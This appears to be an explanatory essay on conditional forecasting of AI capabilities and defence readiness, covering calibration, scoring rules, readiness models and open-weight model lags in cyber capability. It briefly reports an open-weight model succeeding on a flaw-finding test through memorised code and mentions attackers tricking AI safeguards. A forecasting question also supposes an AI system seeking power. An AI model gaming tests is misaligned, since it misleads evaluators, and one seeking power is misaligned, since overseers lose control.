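# Conditional forecasts of AI capabilities and defences, and how their calibration can be checked

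## What a conditional forecast says and what calibration measures

A conditional forecast is an estimate of the probability that one event will happen if another event, the condition, happens. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) need such estimates because governments and companies want to know both when a new capability will arrive and whether the defences will be working by then. A defence here is any measure that reduces harm from the capability, whether it is in the AI system, in a company's procedures or in society at large.

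The running example is an invented question. Suppose that by the end of 2028 an AI system, with no human help, takes control of a simulated regional power grid in a public test. Within a year of that test, will the operators of the real grid show in a live drill that they can run it by hand for 48 hours? Passing the test is the capability threshold, the defined level of performance that AI may or may not reach. The year is the window, the time the operators have to get the defence working. A forecaster answers with a probability, say 30%.

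### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

A stands for "an AI system passes the test by the end of 2028" and B for "the operators pass the drill by the end of 2029". The fixed date in B is a simplification. If the operators' window instead started on the day the capability arrived, B would have no meaning in futures without A, because there would be no day to count from.

The forecaster can imagine 100 equally likely ways the years to 2029 could go, and sort them. The counts are made up for illustration.

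| | Defence working | Defence not working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Capability does not arrive | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

A marginal probability is the chance of one event, whether or not the other happens. In this example, the chance that the capability arrives, P(A), is 40%, and the chance that the defence works, P(B), is 18%. A joint probability is the chance that both happen, and P(A and B) is 12%. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that the other happens. Out of 100 possible futures, the capability arrives in 40, and the defence works in 12 of those 40, so P(B given A) is 30%.

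P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

The upright bar means "given". A forecaster asked loosely how likely the defence is to be ready can answer 18% (the overall chance), 12% (the chance that the capability arrives and the defence is ready) or 30% (the chance that the defence is ready given that the capability arrives) without changing their mind. A planner might care most about the 28% chance that the capability arrives and the defence is missing. That sounds milder than "if it comes, there is a 70% chance we won't be ready", but the 70% is the same 28% divided by the 40% chance that the capability arrives. Reversing the order of the two events changes the question, and the chance that the capability has arrived given that the defence is working is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

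The law of total probability goes the other way, from conditional probabilities back to a marginal one:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.18

The overall chance of B is a weighted average of the two conditional chances, so it has to lie between 10% and 30%. A forecaster who gives those two figures and then puts the defence at 35% overall is being inconsistent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about what automated forecasters can and cannot yet do, describes the same four cells as implicit in a conditional forecast, using an election as the condition and the state of the economy as the outcome.

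### Calibration

If an AI system has passed the test by 2030 and the operators have failed the drill, that one case can't show whether the 30% was wrong, because a forecaster who gives 30% expects failure seven times in ten. It takes a collection of forecasts to show whether the forecaster's probabilities can be trusted.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a statistical paper on judging yes/no forecasts, defines calibration using conditional probability. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every value x that the forecaster states, the event has probability x in the cases where they stated x.

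To check it, group the resolved forecasts by the probability stated and count. Here is an invented record of 200 of them.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 7 | 9% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 16 | 32% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 14 | 47% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 14 | 70% |

In the upper rows, the stated and observed figures nearly agree. In the two lowest rows, events happened less often than the forecaster predicted, which is consistent with overconfidence. But in small groups, chance alone can produce large gaps. If the true probability was 70% and the 20 outcomes were independent, there would be 11 events or fewer about one time in nine, so that row is weak evidence of overconfidence. In the 90% row, chance would produce 14 events or fewer only about one time in ninety, so bad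 luck is an unlikely explanation.

Statisticians often draw such a table as a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal, apart from noise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* adds a band around the diagonal that covers 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce by chance. Only a curve that leaves the band is good evidence of miscalibration.

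*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a table of this kind for 85 forecasts of rain. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, found that rain followed the stated probabilities to some degree, but that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If it rains in a city on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to separate calibration from resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. (In forecasting, "resolution" also means the ruling on whether an event happened.) The long-run frequency of an event is its base rate, and a forecaster who always states it will be calibrated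 for as long as the base rate holds. Similarly, if one in five defences is ready in time, a forecaster who says 20% for each is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an official decide which of them needs money.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes/no event means how close they come to 0% or 100%. Calibration is needed as a constraint because anyone can make sharp forecasts by stating more confidence than they have.

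### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome, and the average score over many questions reflects both calibration and resolution. Brier worried that weather forecasters would choose forecasts to improve their scores instead of reporting what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because a forecaster expects to score best by reporting their true belief.

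For a yes/no event, let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scale runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are double those on the scale now common for yes/no events.

It takes one line of algebra to see that the score is proper. If the forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

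q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. Without the squaring, reporting one's true belief no longer minimises the expected penalty. If the penalty is the plain distance between p and o, someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that a linear score for continuous quantities looks natural but is improper.

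The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, the score for an event given probability p is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public tournament Good Judgment Open evaluates forecasts with the Brier score, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

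A cautious forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, while a confident one gives 95% to each. Lower scores are better throughout.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average, 7 of 10 happen | Average, 9 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Confident, Brier | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Cautious, logarithmic | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
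| Confident, logarithmic | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

When seven of the ten happen, the more cautious forecast scores better under both rules. When nine happen, the more confident forecast scores better, even though 95% was a little too high. The break-even frequency is 82.5% under the Brier score and about 85% under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong can recover from the resulting Brier score of 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

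The scores can also rank a forecaster who separates likely from unlikely events above one who only repeats the base rate. In the invented record of 200 forecasts above, 62 events happened, so the base rate was 31%. Someone who said 31% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.214. The forecaster in the table was overconfident but had a better score of 0.176. The Brier score splits exactly into parts that explain the difference. The base rate alone gives 0.2139, miscalibration adds 0.0066, and resolution, the separation of likely from unlikely events, subtracts 0.0445, for a total of 0.1760. Resolution therefore improved this forecaster's score by nearly seven times as much as miscalibration worsened it.

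Brier's own example supports the same conclusion. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while stating the base rate of 30% each time would have scored 0.42. That comparison is generous to the base-rate method, because nobody knows the base rate of a coming period in advance. Guessing 20% each time would have scored 0.44.

Average scores of this kind are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery caution that when the questions differ, a better score may reflect more predictable events. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure the improvement over a reference such as the base rate. Skill scores are generally no longer proper, so forecasters can gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe, though this gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

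### Calibration in a three-year tournament

Some of the best evidence on how well calibrated people can be about world affairs comes from Moore and colleagues, who analysed three years of data from a forecasting tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored the tournament, and the data come from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that outlasted its four rivals. They comprise 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. IARPA wrote the questions and aimed for hard ones, leaving out events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters could update as often as they liked and regularly received Brier scores as feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability.

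The measure of calibration here differs slightly from the one in the table above. The researchers defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, so someone who gave "yes" 30% counted as 70% confident in "no". Average confidence was 65.4%, and the favoured outcome occurred 63.3% of the time. Forecasters were therefore overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as 3%. An earlier review, mostly of laboratory studies, had found 9%. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people in teams by only 0.7.

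Most of the miscalibration was at the highest confidence levels. Forecasters said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. The logarithmic score would have given an infinite penalty to every forecast that was certain and wrong. Forecasters who rated themselves more expert on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it, and forecasters did not visibly improve with more years in the tournament.

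Of the 344 questions, 72 were conditional. In one, forecasters estimated the chance of another North Korean nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to a sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. The researchers could score only the estimate whose condition came true.

The 3% is not a reliable guide for questions about AI in 2028, because the tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average and most resolved within a year. Confidence and accuracy rose together as the closing date approached and news came in. The power-grid question has a horizon of several years, and Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which political experts were over 20% overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields.

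### Who makes forecasts about AI

Survey panels collect probabilities from chosen groups at regular intervals. The largest is probably the one described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts, the general public and superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) every month. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone answer, and also draw on selected "Pro Forecasters". Modelling groups, such as the AI Futures Project, calculate arrival dates from explicit assumptions about trends. The newest forecasters are automated systems built on language models, which read the news and reason about a question much as a person would. In February, Metaculus (2026) still found that its human professionals outperformed the AI systems. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters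 on ForecastBench* reported that several models matched superforecasters, within statistical error, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human side of that comparison was a single snapshot from 2024. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with humans in third and fourth place, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These results don't settle how well AI systems answer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted thought current systems still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional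 questions.

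## Estimating whether defences will be ready in time

In the power-grid question, the operators had a fixed deadline, the end of 2029. Planners usually care more about a deadline that moves with the threat, because if the capability arrives a year early, they need the defence a year early too. Let C be the date when the capability arrives, D the date when the defence starts working, and w the length of the window. The defence is ready in time if D is no later than C + w. Since the capability may arrive decades from now or never, the forecaster also picks a cut-off date t and looks only at futures in which the capability arrives by then. The quantity to estimate is

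P(D ≤ C + w | C ≤ t)

For the grid, t is the end of 2028 and w is one year. The defence counts as ready if the operators pass their drill before any AI system passes its test (D comes before C) and the defence still works when the capability arrives.

### Why comparing medians doesn't answer the question

Forecasters often publish a median date for an event, the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having happened. Subtracting the median for a capability from the median for the defence against it can give a misleading estimate of how long a window the defence needs. If the medians are 2029 for the capability and 2030 for the defence, a one-year window would look just long enough.

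In this invented example, the capability is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2027, 2029 or 2031, and the defence is equally likely to start working at the start of 2028, 2030 or 2032. The median is therefore 2029 for the capability and 2030 for the defence in every row. The window is one year and the cut-off is 2029.

| How the dates go together | Defence date if capability comes in 2027 | If in 2029 | If in 2031 | Chance of being ready, given arrival by 2029 |
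|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence always a year behind | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 100% |
| Dates unrelated | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | 50% |
| Early arrival catches defenders out | 2030 | 2032 | 2028 | 0% |

So the same pair of medians is compatible with both guaranteed success and guaranteed failure, because medians don't show which dates occur together. They also cover futures in which the capability arrives after the cut-off, which the condition excludes. A defence with a 60% chance of never working has no median date, but it could still have a 40% chance of being ready in time.

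### A worked example

A forecaster can instead estimate the chance that the defence will be ready for each year in which the capability might arrive, then average those chances, weighted by how likely each year is. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2029 and the defence must be ready by the end of the year after the capability arrives. The figures are again invented.

| Capability arrives in | Chance, given arrival by 2029 | Chance that the defence is ready by the end of the next year | Product |
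|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.46 |

The estimated probability that defences will be ready in time is 46% overall, but only 20% if the capability arrives in 2027. The capability has a one-in-five chance of arriving that year, and those cases account for about 30% of the probability that defences won't be ready.

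The 46% can also change when the forecaster learns nothing new about the defence. If faster AI progress reverses the first column, so that 2027 has a probability of 0.5 and 2029 only 0.2, the estimate falls to 34%. A drop can mean that the defence is now expected later or that the capability is expected sooner, so readers need to check which.

The window in this example is a little imprecise, because "the end of the next year" is almost two years away if the capability arrives in January and little more than one if it arrives in December. A forecaster who needs a precise window can do the same calculation in months.

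A forecaster who thought the two dates were unrelated would give the readiness figures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They would put the chance of the defence working at 20% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2030, regardless of whether or when the capability arrives. A later arrival of the capability would make the defence more likely to be ready only because more time had passed.

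But the dates may well be related. If an early arrival would prompt defenders to speed up, so that the chances of readiness are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6, the overall estimate rises to 50.5%. If an early arrival would instead disrupt their plans, and the chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it falls to 41%. The overall estimate moves by only about five percentage points because half the weight is on 2029, where the chance of readiness stays the same. For 2027 alone, the chance is 35% in the first case and 10% in the second, so dependence matters most to someone planning for an early arrival.

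### What links the two dates

AI that creates a threat can also speed up work on the defence. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Mozilla, which had access to the model, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to the team's improvements in steering them and filtering their output. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla warned other developers that they might have to put fixing security bugs ahead of all their other work.

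Firefox has a paid security team, but much of the world's software depends on small groups of maintainers who were already short of time. The same AI can slow their defence down. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reported that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from around nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that duplicate reports had made the private security mailing list for its core code "almost entirely unmanageable", because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If too few people can check reports and write fixes, finding flaws faster doesn't bring D forward by much.

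Alarm can also bring in money and staff. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five industry coalitions for securing open-source software announced within two months. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed one of them, Lightwell, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. It had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. In July, the US government also started a programme called Gold Eagle to speed up the repair of flaws. Few defences will get this much support, and a warning doesn't guarantee any. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington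 and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

Defences are less likely to be ready if a capability arrives earlier than expected. If defenders plan for it to arrive in 2029 and it arrives in 2027, for example, they won't yet have the staff and equipment budgeted for 2028. Rapid AI progress could also create several threats at once that all require the same specialists.

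The balance between these links probably depends on the length of the window. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises a rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in June. According to this summary, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack takes, but with enough investment the advantage may later shift to defenders. If that is right, much of AI's help to defenders could arrive after a short window has closed. A forecaster who raises the chance of readiness because AI will also help defenders should therefore ask how much of that help would arrive within w.

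### If work starts only when the capability arrives

Sometimes nobody starts on a defence until the threat is real. The simplest model for this case is a constant rate, under which an unfinished defence has the same chance of reaching completion in every month, however long the work has been going on. If m is the median time to readiness, half of such defences are still unfinished after m months, a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. The unfinished share after w months is 2^(−w/m), so the chance of being ready in time is

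P = 1 − 2^(−w/m)

With a median of 24 months, the chance of finishing in any given month is just under 3%.

| Window | Chance of being ready, m = 24 months |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 11% |
| 8 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 29% |
| 24 months | 50% |

The estimate depends only on the ratio of w to m, so halving the time the work takes helps as much as doubling the window. This matters when one is much easier to do than the other.

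If defenders start work 12 months before the capability arrives and the window is 4 months, they have 16 months in total. In the model, this head start raises their chance of being ready in time from 11% to 37%.

Assuming a single constant rate for the whole job often overstates the chance of finishing early, because most defences need several steps in a row. For example, someone has to confirm a software flaw before anyone writes a fix. Suppose there are two steps, each with the same constant rate, and the median for the whole job is still 24 months. The chance of finishing within 4 months is then about 3% instead of 11%, and the chance of finishing within 12 months is about 21% instead of 29%.

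The rate can also fall over time, because defenders tend to finish the easy cases first. Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software looks like an example. The number of patched flaws was 97 as of 22 May, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and 202 by early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put it at 217. Fixes slowed from about seven a week over the summer to about two a week in the autumn, although the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000 in the second period. At a constant rate per flaw, a growing backlog should have produced more fixes each week.

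Part of the slowdown may come from how fixes are recorded. Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and it didn't update the record from May until around the start of September. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in its criticism, because it sells information about software flaws. Still, the drop is large enough that a forecaster shouldn't assume the early pace of fixes will last.

The formula also implies that the chance of readiness approaches 100% if the window is long enough, but some defences never work and some old machines never receive an update. The rate may also jump partway through the window, for instance when a first serious attack persuades a government to fund the defence. A forecaster can handle both problems by giving separate estimates for each period and a separate probability that the defence never arrives.

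### Estimating the window from the spread of AI models

The window for preparing defences against misuse is often the time between the first AI system with a dangerous capability and the moment when almost anyone can use such a system. The first system usually belongs to a company that keeps it closed. Customers use it over the internet, and the company can monitor them, refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. After its release, the developer can't withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

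The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the limited time before a new AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that although the best models cost more and more to train, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Keeping that ability out of the wrong hands forever would therefore require policing more and more people and smaller and smaller computers. She would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that adaptation is a crucial complement to controlling what AI systems can do.

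Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, which makes w longer. Researchers can get better at forecasting a specific capability, so that defenders start before it arrives (the head start described above). A law can have either effect. She doesn't claim that this will be enough. The buffer could be too short or the defences too hard to build, and someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, in which case w is close to zero.

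The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a first estimate of w. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its measure combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

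Epoch warned that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The estimate is a good summary of how far behind open-weight models are, but it is not the same quantity as the window w. Suppose a closed model appears in January, a better one in April, and an open-weight model matches the first in June. Defenders had five months from the capability's arrival, but under Epoch's rule the lag on that day is two months, because closed models first surpassed the open-weight model's level in April. Averaging over every day has the opposite effect, since the lag grows between open-weight releases.

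In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' hacking ability and release dates directly, which is closer to what the formula needs. On 70 short tasks ranging from near-beginner to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. Open-weight models from 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

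AISI regarded the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result measures the lag in attacking undefended networks. The researchers did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably made those models look slightly worse than they are. AISI also said its results don't show anything about other capabilities, so a forecaster who needs a window for biology or power grids can't simply use the four-month estimate.

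Other estimates of the lag in hacking are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests a broader range of capabilities, found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind across its evaluations (CAISI, 2026), while AISI found the same model only five months behind on its short tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported an estimate of 5.7 months from the research firm Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the most recent figure, from October, which is six to seven months on a cyber index. Here is what these lags would mean for a defence with a median of 24 months and no head start.

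| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 | 11% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 11% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | 18% |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | 16–18% |
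| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 21% |

All of these lags are for capabilities that open-weight models had already matched. AISI said in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April. They soon did on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, released in August, turned flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, from April, had managed 56. The window was therefore about four months for this one fairly well-defined capability.

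Test scores can overstate a model's capability. In a different test, the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so it isn't clear whether memorisation makes the measured lag between open-weight and closed models too short or too long.

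Forecasters also have to decide what "widely available" means. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. For an attacker with one home computer, a 12-month window may be more realistic than a 4-month one, which would raise the estimate from 11% to at most 29%. I wouldn't put much weight on the longer window for hacking, since an attacker can rent computing power. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices.

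A developer can extend the window, but usually not by much. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In the constant-rate model, adding two weeks to a four-month window raises the chance that a defence will be ready in time by about one percentage point. Two weeks may be enough to fix particular flaws, but it won't do much for a defence that takes years.

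Finally, defenders have less time than the lag if attackers get at a closed model before open-weight models catch up, perhaps by stealing its weights or tricking its safeguards. They have more time against attackers who need months to turn a new tool into a working operation. The lag also doesn't measure progress on the defence, and many defenders have no access to the best closed models while it lasts.

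### What counts as ready

A forecast about readiness needs a definition of "ready" that an outsider can check. It could mean that the defence is available, that the people who need it have deployed it, or that it works when someone attacks. These can be years apart.

For software flaws, it can be unclear when a defence counts as "available". In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the security researcher Roi Nisimi discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from the versions people use. A forecaster might count such a flaw as fixed while users are still exposed. Even after a fixed version is released, users have to install it. Anthropic describes an industry convention of waiting around 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update.

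AI makes that delay more dangerous because it helps attackers work out from a fix what was wrong with the old version. This used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that current models can do much of this analysis. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could identify the flaws behind Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A fix that counts as available can therefore temporarily leave users worse off than if nobody had published it.

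The share of flaws fixed also depends on the denominator. VulnCheck divided 217 fixes by 37,966 findings, which gives about 0.6%. Dividing by the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public gives 3%. In May, 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects, or 6%, had a patch. Many findings will never need a fix, because 1,654 are duplicates and Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that only the open-source part of the project is visible from outside, so flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products don't appear. "Will most flaws found by AI have a fix within a year?" is therefore a bad forecasting question unless it comes with a list of flaws and a named source for settling the answer.

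DNA-order screening, which Toner mentions as a defence against engineered pathogens, has the same problem. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. Three possible criteria, made up for illustration, show how far apart the meanings are:

- Available: at least one screening tool on the market flags every sequence on a published list.
- Deployed: the companies that make 95% of the DNA sold worldwide screen every order.
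- Effective under attack: independent testers place 100 disguised orders with companies of their choice, and none gets through.

An attacker can order from the companies outside the 95%, so the second criterion could be met while the third is far from met. The third is also hard to assess in advance. If the concern is that AI will help people disguise their orders, the testers need an AI system that can do this, and they may not have one until the capability has arrived.

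To see how much the definition matters, suppose the window is 12 months and the median time to readiness is 6 months for "available", 24 for "deployed" and 60 for "effective under attack". These medians are invented. The last column uses the model with two consecutive steps, adjusted to have the same median.

| Meaning of "ready" | Median time | Constant-rate model | Two-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
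| Available | 6 months | 75% | 85% |
| Deployed | 24 months | 29% | 21% |
| Effective under attack | 60 months | 13% | 5% |

Switching models changes each estimate by about 10 percentage points at most. In the constant-rate model, changing the definition of "ready" from "available" to "effective under attack" lowers the estimate by 62 points, from 75% to 13%. Two forecasters who give these different estimates may therefore agree about the capability, the defence and the mathematics, and differ only in what they mean by "ready".

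## How conditional questions are put to forecasters

Forecasters who agree on what "ready" means still need questions that a busy expert can answer. Researchers studying AI have asked people for forecasts conditional on single events, whole scenarios and long chains of steps. Some have also brought forecasters together to debate before giving their final estimates.

### Conditional trees

People need to judge the risk of an AI disaster by 2100 well before then, so it helps to know which earlier events to watch for. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding these events. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters.

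In an interview of about an hour, each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly raise their probability of extinction. They picked the best candidate and said how likely extinction would be if that event happened. The interviewer usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, which forks at each event. The figure at the end of a branch is the probability of extinction in that future.

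A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions. One suggestion was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. The finished question resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their forecast of the final outcome. They measured the improvement with the logarithmic score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and says so, their expected logarithmic penalty is

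H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

One superforecaster put the overall probability of extinction at 0.1%. They gave the question about being shut out of ordinary life a 0.5% chance of resolving "yes", and a 10% chance of extinction if it did. Together, these answers imply that the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen is (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of this | Probability of extinction | Expected penalty |
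|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.1% | 0.00791 |
| The event happened | 0.5% | 10% | 0.32508 |
| The event did not happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00432 |

Weighting the last two rows by their chances gives an average penalty of 0.00592. Learning the answer therefore reduces the expected penalty by 0.00198, or 25% of the original 0.00791. Learning whether extinction would happen would reduce it by 100%. The researchers ranked questions by this percentage rather than by the absolute reduction because people who start out nearly certain have little penalty to remove.

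A likely event that barely changes the forecast is worth much less. If this superforecaster had given another event a 40% chance, and that event would have raised their forecast only from 0.1% to 0.15%, the figure would have been about 1%.

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of 75 questions, because rating them all carefully would have taken too long. Thirteen questions, including two popular ones from Metaculus, went into a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters rated two more later, and eleven experts rated some of the thirteen. Here are seven of the fifteen questions, with the average percentage for each group.

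| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
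| AI investment is high, making AI safe looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from Metaculus) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The superforecasters' top question and the experts' second-ranked question both combine a danger with a defence that fails. That makes some sense, since a capability is more alarming when nobody can defend against it.

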